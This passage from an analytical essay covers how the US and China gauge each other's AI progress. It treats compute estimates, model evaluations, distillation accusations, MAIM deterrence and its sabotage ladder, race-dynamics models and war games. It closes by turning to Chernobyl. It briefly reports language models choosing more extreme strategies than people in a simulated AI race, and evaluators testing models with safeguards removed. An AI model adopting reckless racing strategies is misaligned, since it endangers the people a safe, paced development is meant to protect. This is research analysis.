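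Satellites can photograph data centers, and the cooling equipment and power lines suggest how much electricity a site can use. An Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of cooling and networking, so a 100-megawatt site could run about 70,000 of them. Huawei's chips do less work per watt, so analysts also need to know which chips are inside. Even then, they can't easily tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

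### Papers, hiring and stolen files

Papers and job advertisements give some idea of what a lab is trying to do. A company that starts recruiting chip designers is probably planning a chip. A researcher who stops publishing may have joined a secret project, or just a company with strict rules about publishing. Neither sign shows whether the work succeeded.

Analysts can also miss public information. DeepSeek openly released V3, with a detailed paper, a month before R1 caused alarm. Yet senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 surprised them, according to Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Arnold, a political scientist who wants military-grade security for high-risk models, argues that analysts focus too much on chips, computing power and data centers. DeepSeek credited much of its success to better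 algorithms, which satellites can't detect. American analysts also have many labs to watch. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American labs and dozens of capable Chinese ones.

Espionage can uncover much more. *Superintelligence Strategy* claims that spying on most AI companies would take only an undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging program. An intruder could then read about internal test scores, failed training runs and release dates. Arnold thinks China has the easier job, because security at American labs is lax and Chinese labs are harder to infiltrate. The models that Chinese companies release openly offset some of China's advantage.

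A spy trying to learn how capable a rival's AI is will probably discover the rival's methods too. The rival can't tell whether the spy came to measure its progress or copy its methods, and will tighten security either way.

### How the uncertainties multiply

Counting chips is not enough to judge a rival's AI, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Researchers account for both with "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

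Suppose American analysts estimate that a hidden Chinese project has used 10^26 computing operations, and they trust this figure to within a factor of 2. They assume that Chinese algorithms are as efficient as American ones, but think the Chinese algorithms could be up to five times better or worse. The project's effective compute, which accounts for algorithmic efficiency, could then be anywhere from 10^25 operations (1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10 of the estimate) to 10^27 (2 × 5 = 10 times the estimate), a hundredfold range.

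Those extremes occur only if both errors are in the same direction. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 5.8 either way, since √((ln 2)² + (ln 5)²) ≈ 1.75 and e^1.75 ≈ 5.8. A perfect count of the computing would reduce that factor only to 5, so better satellites would help much less than better knowledge of the rival's algorithms.

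In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner forecast that effective compute would grow about tenfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold error in estimating a hidden project's effective compute means the project could be a year ahead of the best estimate or a year behind it.

### What released models show

Once a rival releases a model, analysts can test it directly. In July 2026 two government offices, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One test used 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best American models did so for 20 of the 41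 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5.

These were preliminary results from a small number of tests. The testers could also try the American models with their safeguards switched off, which a Chinese government office could not do. A Chinese tester using the public versions would get refusals and might underestimate what the models could do.

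Labs also have internal models, so a release shows only the minimum they can do, and shows it late. The observation lag is the time between a developer making progress and its rival learning about it.

### How far behind is China?

Public estimates of the US–China gap mostly compare released models. Some measure the gap in months, including those from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress; CAISI (2026), which tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro; and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Others compare scores. Caixin Global (2026) reported the figure from Stanford's AI Index, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gave one from Bloomberg Intelligence. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, published another in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

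| Period or date | Source | Chinese models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| April 2026 | Caixin Global, from the AI Index | 2.7 percent |
| April 2026 | CAISI | about 8 months |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | 6 percent |
| October 2026 | China Daily | about 3 percent |
| November 2026 | Ahmed | possibly up to 9 months |

The 90 days that Reuters' source mentioned is shorter than any of these gaps in months.

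The percentages don't convert into months, and they depend heavily on the test. In the same month that K3 did so badly at hacking, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A military planner would care more about the hacking results.

Even on a single test, the gap in months depends on how analysts define it. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that scores jump with each release, so two models rarely have the same score. Suppose American models score 140 in January and 150 in July, and a Chinese model scores 145 in October. The gap is nine months if analysts count from the January model, which the Chinese model has passed, and three months if they count from the July model, which it hasn't reached. The blogger prefers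 to draw a smooth line between the American scores, which reaches 145 in April and makes the gap six months.

### The distillation dispute

A Chinese model's score may not measure Chinese developers' own ability if much of the model's skill comes from distilling American models, which means training on their answers. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu).

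CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that U.S. agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of how Chinese companies develop AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (small pieces of text) since at least late 2024, spreading their requests across many accounts to avoid detection. Moonshot alone allegedly drew on 18 American models. The agencies thought Beijing tacitly encouraged this but did not direct it. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that they thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

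In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report, which similarly found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The committees drew partly on classified briefings (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*) and put some material in a classified annex. Outsiders therefore can't fully check how much of China's progress the committees attribute to distillation, or why.

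China's Commerce Ministry called the September accusations groundless and described distillation as a normal technical and commercial matter, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It also accused Washington of "anxiety and double standards" and threatened countermeasures (Associated Press, in KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*). The Foreign Ministry attributed Chinese AI to technological self-reliance (The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). A research center at Fudan University in Shanghai saw the American campaign as preparation for export controls and sanctions aimed at models and algorithms.

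The charge of double standards has some force. The American agencies acknowledged that distillation is common in legitimate research, and American AI companies face lawsuits over their use of copyrighted work. The Chinese denials are less convincing. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a translation of a July statement about K3, notes that the ministry denied any distillation of American models while arguing that both countries do it widely. DeepSeek's earlier denial was narrower. The company said it had not intentionally used synthetic data generated by OpenAI for V3, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*.

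American labs can see the queries that reach their models, so they have good evidence that distillation happened, but they know much less about how much it helped. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and even 100 billion distilled tokens would be less than 1 percent of that. But small amounts of well-chosen text can have large effects. DeepSeek greatly improved several smaller models from Alibaba and Meta by training them on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1.

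A distilled model is still useful to whoever has it. The House report warned that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity, and a model is no less dangerous because it learned hacking from an American one. But its score is weaker evidence of what its makers could do alone. If Chinese labs depend on American models' answers, they may follow the leaders closely without being able to overtake them. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that abilities gained through distillation might not last once American companies detected and blocked it (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

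American officials may also miss an advance that Chinese researchers made themselves if they attribute every one to copying. A widening gap would not settle whether China's advances came from copying. Ahmed links the possible nine-month gap to both a crackdown on distillation and export controls, and their effects would be hard to separate.

### What China can see of American AI

If the American accusations are correct, Chinese companies know the released American models very well, because millions of queries test a model thoroughly as well as providing training data. They can learn much less about how much computing went into the models. Epoch AI estimates the computing used to train models and grades its confidence in each estimate. It is "confident" about DeepSeek's R1, but calls its figure for GPT-5 "speculative" and has no estimate for many of Anthropic's and Google's models. Openness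 explains the difference better than nationality does, since the figure for Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max is also "speculative".

Detailed Chinese assessments of unreleased American models are hard to find in public. China Daily compares the two countries' top models, and the ministries' statements are more about American motives than American strength. Chinese intelligence agencies presumably make their own estimates, with much the same difficulty as the Americans. American companies' financial reports make their spending on chips fairly easy to follow, but the efficiency of their newest algorithms is secret. A Chinese analyst who looks only at released models may think China has nearly caught up, while one who has read METR's findings on Anthropic may suspect the United States is far ahead.

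The United States and China could soon see less of each other's AI. American companies have good reason to restrict access to their models if rivals are copying them. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Either step would protect valuable technology but also remove some of the rival's best evidence of what the models can do.

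### Deterrence that depends on observation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a theory of deterrence that depends on states being able to watch their rivals. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack first. States that expect their rivals to sabotage any bid for an AI monopoly have little reason to attempt one.

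*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of possible actions. States start with espionage, then secretly degrade training runs or make chips fail. If that isn't enough, they openly launch cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, and might then bomb these sites. Hendrycks and his coauthors think such attacks are much easier to carry out than to prevent. Burying a data center deep underground could make construction take three to five times as long, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get at it.

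A state that would sabotage a rival's dangerous AI project has to notice it in time and distinguish it from an ordinary commercial one. The proposal relies on espionage for this, but also predicts that the threat of sabotage will push states into accepting inspections. It cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed observation flights over their territory.

Arnold considers observation the weak point of the theory. American officials might see China stockpiling chips, conclude that it was close to superintelligence, and sabotage what was really a national cloud computing service. Their spies might also miss a powerful new model design until it was too late to respond. Arnold also worries that AI could progress too fast for anyone to gather clear evidence, and that each side might attack early because it expected the other to do so.

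The threat of sabotage also gives a state a reason to look weak. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force to deter an attack, but under MAIM a leader would want to understate progress to avoid one. Arnold expects states to spread false information for this purpose. A rival would then have good reason to doubt even an honest statement that a project was going badly.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* holds that a standoff of this kind is stable only if each side has enough visibility into the other's AI projects and enough ability to sabotage them. Tighter security at the labs would reduce both. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, which would be far more dangerous.

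Some writers think the uncertainty itself is the main danger. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be safer than a long period in which nobody knows who is ahead. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also depends on transparency, and a government that believes AI is decisive has strong reasons to keep its work secret.

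### Whether a state could hide its project

A state that fears sabotage might try to keep its whole project secret. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that this would be unlikely to work. Katzke and Futerman identify three situations in which the United States could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals don't realize how important superintelligence is. But then they aren't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
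- Its rivals think they have a good enough chance of winning. But then the race is very close, and nobody has time to spare for safety.
- Its rivals don't know how far the project has got.

The last of these requires the secrecy to hold. Katzke and Futerman expect it to fail, because China could monitor the project's electricity use, construction, supply chains and researchers. They also describe a dilemma in which China can copy the work and keep up if its spies can get into the project, but may decide it has to attack if they can't.

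This can be true even if Arnold is right that the visible signs are unreliable, because detecting a large project is much easier than measuring its progress. China might well learn that the United States was building superintelligence without learning whether success was three months or three years away. The project might also be harder to detect than Katzke and Futerman expect. American companies already build huge data centers for ordinary customers, and a secret government project could use part of one. China might then find out only through a leak late in the project, when it would have little time to check the leak before deciding whether to attack.

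## Models of a race in which rivals hide their progress

Secrecy might make an AI race safer, because a developer that can't tell how close its rival is has less reason to cut corners to stay in front. The best-known mathematical model of an AI race supports this idea, but in later models it holds under narrower conditions. In the most recent model, secrecy can also make the race more dangerous. Rivals who can hide their progress for long enough may be unable to slow down together, because neither would notice in time that the other had cheated.

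All these models are very simple and leave out spies, allies and elections, but a reader can see exactly which of their assumptions make secrecy safe or dangerous.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, its AI works with probability 0.8 and causes a disaster with probability 0.2. The other teams' precautions make no difference, because those teams never finish.

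A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. The value a team places on a rival's success depends on the enmity between them, e. At e = 0 it values the rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters. When μ is high, teams usually differ so much in capability that cutting corners seldom changes who wins.

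Armstrong and colleagues then worked out the teams' equilibrium safety levels, at which no team could do better by changing only its own level. These levels depend on what the teams know.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level, s. Suppose one team lowers its level by a small ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), or complete safety if μ/(en) exceeds 1.

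If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to a limit of 1. Strong teams can be careful because they expect to win, while weak teams have little chance of winning safely and so give up little by taking risks.

If everyone knows everything, only the gap between the two best teams matters. The leader chooses a safety level equal to that gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At any higher level, the runner-up could gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking the leader.

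For example, let e be 1 and μ be 2, and suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7. If each knows only its own, the leader picks a safety level of 0.9 and the risk of disaster is 10 percent. If they learn how close they are, the leader's safety level drops to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 percent. If the capabilities are instead 1.8 and 0.5, learning the gap lets the leader take every precaution, and the risk falls from 10 percent to zero.

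The table gives the risk of disaster averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, total ignorance is always safest. In 2013 the three researchers thought AI was close to that condition, since people knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. The other two columns are more relevant to a secrecy spiral, because a government knows something about its own program even when it can't see its rival's program. Disclosure raises the risk from 33 to 42 percent between two bitter enemies, but lowers it from 56 to 42 percent between milder rivals in a race where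 skill counts for less. With five teams it makes almost no difference, since one of them is nearly always close behind the leader.

The race model by Armstrong and colleagues doesn't support secrecy in general, although people often cite it for the dangers of transparency. They suggested that teams share more when capability and enmity are both low, and keep what they know secret when either is higher. They added in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust teams would need for any agreement.

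Reducing what the loser stands to lose also makes disclosure less dangerous. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) used the same model to study a promise by all competing companies to give part of their profits to good causes if they win. Suppose the winner gives away half its profits, and the companies consider such a donation half as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 1 then effectively falls to about 0.67. With two companies, a μ of 2 and all capabilities known, the risk of disaster drops from 42 to 30 percent. Bova and colleagues also found that companies would rarely want to withdraw from the promise after learning each other's capabilities.

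### When luck also decides the winner

In the model of Armstrong and his coauthors, the team with the highest score always wins, so the smallest advantage is worth a great deal. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped this assumption. They also made the competitors two states developing a dangerous military technology. As before, each state's performance is its capability minus its safety level, but the better performer now wins only with a certain probability:

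Chance that state 1 wins = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here k₁ and k₂ are the two states' performances, e is the constant about equal to 2.718, and m is the race's "decisiveness". If m is 0, each state has an even chance of winning. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6 and 99 percent when m is 50.

Cutting corners on safety is less tempting when luck plays a larger part in who wins. If two equally capable states both develop with complete safety and have an enmity of 0.9, each has an even chance of getting 1 by winning or 0.1 by losing, for an average of 0.55. If one of them lowers its safety level to 0.9 when luck matters more (m = 1), its chance of winning barely rises and its average result falls to 0.52. When luck matters less (m = 6), the same change raises its average to 0.62, so it gains by cutting corners.

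In this model, disclosure therefore leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut their precautions to win if they discover they are close. The first effect is stronger in most races, except when the race is highly decisive and enmity is high. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with a μ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the second effect becomes stronger at a decisiveness of m = 6. Below that, hidden capabilities are more dangerous than known ones.

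The case for hiding can be weak even above the switch. As m grows without limit, this model approaches the one by Armstrong and his coauthors, whose formulas for these settings give a risk of about 49 percent whether or not the states know each other's capabilities.

The decisiveness of the AI race is hard to judge, so Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest looking at how certain the competitors are about what progress requires. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, so nobody knew how much more spending would help. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer, and the Americans began to spend heavily. By this measure, a government that thinks more computing power reliably produces better AI is in a fairly decisive race, or believes it is, while one that expects surprises like DeepSeek's R1 should think luck matters more.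 The researchers warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can itself raise the danger.

They illustrate the model with four historical cases:

- Hidden capabilities, wide gap: the missile race of the 1950s, in which the United States took risks to close an imaginary gap.
- Known capabilities, wide gap: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states without nuclear weapons don't try to race the nuclear powers.
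- Known capabilities, narrow gap: the space race, which the United States joined in earnest only after the public launch of Sputnik.
- Hidden capabilities, narrow gap: South Africa, which had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own.

These cases show that the patterns are possible, but they don't test the model. The United States deployed most of its missiles after learning it was ahead, and states have many reasons to stay in the treaty besides knowing they would lose a race. South Africa fits least well, because it wasn't in a close contest with another state trying to build the same weapon.

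In a plain-language summary of the work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager advise against relying too much on any one model, including their own. They also observe that leading AI labs were publishing their capabilities while still investing heavily in safety, contrary to the older model's prediction. This evidence is weaker now because the labs have become more secretive.

### Slowing down together

In both models, each competitor chooses its precautions once and can't respond to what the other does. A real race lasts for years, so each side can make its restraint depend on the other's. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for pacing, and the heads of several other American AI companies soon expressed support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, published that month, Fudenberg and Koh study when companies could keep to such a pace without a government forcing them.

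In this model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from speed 0 (a pause) to speed 1 (racing). Each company's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company is level with safety research or behind it. Once that company gets ahead, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both companies' profits. Pacing means both companies develop at speed g.

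A company's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Both companies discount future profits at a rate r. If they pace together, with both capabilities growing at a rate g, profits grow at g(α − β), so pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times current profit per unit of time.

What happens next depends on the hazard, λ, the rate at which disasters occur when development has overtaken safety. In the simplest version, λ is constant.

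When λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), both companies earn more by racing and accepting the danger, so pacing fails. When λ is above (1 − g)α, the danger is so great that a company wouldn't want to race even if its rival never responded. In between, each company would like to race while the other paces, but both prefer pacing together to racing together. They can sustain pacing if each keeps to speed g and threatens to race forever once it sees the other go faster.

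The threat works only if the rival discovers cheating soon enough. In this part of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company's progress stays hidden for a fixed lag, L, until it deploys the model. A cheat can therefore race for L units of time while its rival continues to pace, gaining a lead of L × (1 − g). It keeps this lead after the rival finds out and starts to race too. Proposition 4 shows that for this middle range of danger, pacing can last only if L does not exceed a limit, L*.

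### How long a lag pacing can survive

With a constant hazard, the value of cheating is:

B(L) = 1/a − e^(−aL) × (1/a − 1/b)

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. The term 1/a is what a cheat would earn if its rival never noticed, and 1/b is what it would earn if the rival noticed at once. A longer lag moves the result from 1/b toward 1/a. The limit L* is the lag at which cheating and pacing are worth the same, so B(L*) = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

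If g = 0.5, α = 0.20, β = 0.10 and r = 0.15, then a = λ and b = λ + 0.05. Pacing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10, and the middle range of danger runs from λ = 0.05 to λ = 0.10.

At λ = 0.06, a side that cheats earns 16.7 if its rival never notices and 9.1 if its rival notices immediately. Setting 16.67 − e^(−0.06L) × 7.58 equal to 10, the payoff from pacing, gives e^(−0.06L) = 0.88 and a break-even detection lag L* of about 2.1. Cheating earns 9.5 at a lag of 1, so neither side gains from it, but 10.3 at a lag of 3, so pacing breaks down.

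| Hazard λ | Cheating, never noticed | Cheating, noticed at once | Longest lag L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 16.7 | 9.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.07 | 14.3 | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| 0.08 | 12.5 | 7.7 | 8.2 |
| 0.09 | 11.1 | 7.1 | 14 |

An agreement to pace can hold under more secrecy when the technology is more dangerous. Faster safety research also makes this possible. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while λ stays at 0.06, the longest tolerable lag increases from 2.1 to about 7.

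These values are invented and don't show how much secrecy a real agreement could withstand. If one unit of time is a year, even the shortest lag in the table is longer than labs usually keep a model to themselves. But lowering the hazard slightly, to 0.052, reduces the limit to about five months, which is within the range of real delays.

A short lag doesn't guarantee pacing either. Fudenberg and Koh prove that it is an equilibrium for both companies to race, whatever the lag, because a company that expects its rival to race can't stop the race by slowing down alone. Openness makes an agreement to slow down possible, but the companies still have to reach one.

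The model assumes that a hidden AI system earns nothing and endangers nobody until the company deploys it, so the lag delays these effects as well as observation of the system. In reality, internal systems may help a lab do research, as METR found at Anthropic, which would make secret racing more rewarding and the tolerable lag shorter. They may also cause harm inside the lab before release, which would make secret racing less attractive.

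The threat behind pacing also depends on accurate observation. Companies in the model get information about each other late, but it is always correct. Between real rivals, a mistaken report of cheating could start a race that neither wanted, and a threat to race forever would not allow them to stop once they discovered the mistake. An agreement would probably need a milder response to a first suspicion, such as a demand for an explanation.

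Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, perhaps through outside evaluators who work inside the lab.

### When faster news backfires

Two months earlier, the same economists had studied a harsher choice in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where each company can only continue at full speed or stop for good. If one company stops, its rival finds out after a random delay.

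If the delay is usually long, a company that stops alone gains little, because its rival keeps improving, takes its customers and prolongs the danger until the news arrives. Both companies may then race until disaster strikes, although they would have stopped if they had observed each other clearly. In one worked example, this can happen when the average delay is longer than 15 units of time. With a shorter delay, both companies eventually stop in every equilibrium, provided that each knows the other is rational.

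Faster news helps less reliably when the companies distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each company fears its rival may be a fanatic that will never stop. If news travels slowly, the danger keeps growing while each company waits for proof that the other has stopped, so both may be willing to stop on the same day without proof. If news travels a little faster, waiting adds little danger, so each prefers to see the other stop first, and neither stops. News must travel faster still before a company gains by stopping first and trusting a rational rival to follow.

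In the example, each company thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. The companies can stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, and it makes sense for one to stop first if news takes less than about 0.6. Between those figures, every equilibrium ends in disaster. The exact numbers mean little outside the example, but they show that a partial improvement in monitoring could make things worse when rivals trust each other very little.

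### A known gap and a hidden speed-up

The models conflict less than they seem to because they address different questions. Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. study what happens when rivals learn the current gap between them. In these models, neither rival can make its caution conditional on the other's, so each can use the information only to judge how much caution its position allows. Fudenberg and Koh study whether a rival could later speed up undetected. In their model, information lets each side respond to the other, which gives both a reason to hold back.

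A single disclosure and continuous monitoring can have opposite effects. Suppose the United States and China learned that their best internal models were three months apart. If they had no agreement and both governments believed a small lead would be decisive, both could respond by cutting precautions. If they had already agreed to pace their development, regular disclosure would help sustain the agreement because each would soon see if the other secretly sped up. This is an argument for negotiating the agreement and the monitoring together, though a government may refuse to sign before it knows how its models compare with its rival's.

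None of the models includes planners who assume the worst about a rival. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, even when capabilities are hidden, every team knows the true odds of facing a strong or weak rival. A planner who instead assumed the rival was exactly level would act as if the gap were zero, and the formula for known capabilities gives a safety level of zero at that gap. Hidden capabilities may therefore be more dangerous than the averages in the table suggest if governments assume the worst about what they can't see. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite other modeling work in which a competitor that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability, which raises the risk.

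The models also leave out copying. In them, a team never becomes stronger by learning how strong a rival is, so the results apply only to disclosing capability levels and do not support revealing methods.

The competitors also don't decide what to reveal. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the amount of information as fixed from outside and say that future work should let states disclose or spy. If states could choose, a state might want to show its strength when it was far ahead and hide when it was behind. Rivals could then infer something from its silence, which none of these calculations includes.

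The results on pacing may not apply to governments, because Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximizing companies and only suggest that their results might extend to competition between the United States and China. A government that counted its citizens' lives as well as lost profits would have more reason to pace than a company in the model. But one that saw AI as a decisive weapon might find even a rival's small hidden lead intolerable, or respond to cheating with sabotage instead of racing.

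### What people did in a simulated race

Equilibrium calculations assume that players reason correctly, but people often don't. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behaved in a simple online race. The researchers recruited 471 people and, after exclusions and dropouts, analyzed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from 172 pairs.

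Each participant played a company racing against one rival. In every round, each chose either safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned points each round. If both played safe, each earned 1 point, and if both played unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they were level.

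Unsafe choices also created a risk of losing everything at the end. This risk rose with the share of rounds in which a player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum that the researchers varied between groups. They planned to compare maximums of 60 and 90 percent and later added a group at 10 percent. The risk applied only to players who won or tied, so an unsafe winner endangered its own earnings but not its rival's, whereas a real AI disaster could hurt both.

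The experiment did not support its original hypotheses. Players chose unsafe development about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In unplanned analyses, players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 2.4 times as high in one version. This effect fell just short of statistical significance in the type of analysis the researchers had registered before the experiment.

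The effect in the paper's title is weaker. In one analysis, players who had fallen behind after both sides played safe were significantly more likely to choose unsafe development. The result was no longer significant in a similar analysis that left out each player's first move.

The experiment doesn't show how secrecy affects behavior, because every player always saw the opponent's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. The copying effect suggests that visible recklessness can spread, as it does in the pacing model when companies respond to a rival's racing by racing too. But it doesn't show whether people who can't see what their rival is doing would assume caution or recklessness. A second version of the experiment could test this by hiding the opponent's progress from half the pairs.

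In August, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reported a rerun of the game with language models in place of people. The rerun again varied the level of risk and included races between more than two companies. The models played more extreme strategies than people did.

### What players did in war games

War games give players more freedom to hide things. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams, usually of two or three players each, represented the United States, China and two technology companies as they tried to develop extremely powerful AI. The teams chose their moves at the same time and could keep either their research or their political actions secret. The facilitator settled the results of secret moves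 privately. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

Players used secrecy often. States and companies hacked each other, and theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. Whether a secret project succeeded often depended on whether attackers or defenders won. Deception was common too. One company signed a treaty promising not to advance AI until the necessary safety research was complete, then continued the forbidden work in secret. Fudenberg and Koh analyze this kind of cheating, although the players had no formula for when it would benefit them.

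When all research was public, the companies still almost always raced to advance as fast as they could. That fits the warning of Armstrong and his coauthors about close rivals who can see each other, but companies also raced in many games with secret research. Because the teams, not the organizers, chose what to hide, we can't tell from these games whether secrecy or openness produced more racing.

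The evidence is also informal, drawn from the recollections of three facilitators who helped design the game, ruled on the players' moves and wrote the paper. They filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators may have steered the stories, and many of the players already cared about AI risk.

In the facilitators' experience, agreements drafted in a hurry near the end of a game usually failed, and sometimes one side broke them in the final minutes and set off a cyberattack or a military conflict. Games ended best when players recognized the danger early, spent years of game time building trust, and negotiated treaties with rigorous verification of both states and companies.

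## Chernobyl's reactor and the cost of withheld safety knowledge

Secrecy aimed at a rival can also keep the people who run a dangerous technology from learning how it fails, a risk that applies to AI. The best-known case is the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine on April 26, 1986. By the first official count it killed 31 plant workers and emergency responders, and the authorities evacuated 135,000 people. The operators who used the reactor's emergency shutdown that night did not know it could briefly raise the reactor's power, though some of the reactor's designers had known this for more than two years.

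Much of the evidence comes from *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that is usually called INSAG-7. It reprints the findings of a Soviet commission led by Nikolai Shteynberg, an engineer who had worked at Chernobyl, and a separate report by a group that included the heads of the two institutes that developed the reactor. The two groups had opposite reasons to shift the blame, but both acknowledged the reactor's flaws.

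### Two flaws in the RBMK reactor

Chernobyl's reactors were a Soviet type called the RBMK. In these, as in most reactors, uranium atoms split and release neutrons, which split more atoms. Slow neutrons do this far more easily than fast ones. Most Western reactors use water both to slow the neutrons and to carry away heat, so the chain reaction stops if the water is lost. The RBMK uses graphite to slow the neutrons and water to carry away heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons. When it boils, the steam absorbs fewer neutrons while the graphite keeps slowing them, so the reaction speeds up, producing more heat and therefore more steam.

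Engineers measure such changes against β, the small share of neutrons that emerge late, often by several seconds. A reactor normally depends on these late neutrons, which gives people and machines time to respond. If a change adds more than 1β, the reaction can grow without them, and power can multiply in a fraction of a second. If all its water turned to steam, an RBMK with fresh fuel would lose about 2β and shut down, but one with the partly used fuel of normal operation would gain 4β to 5β.

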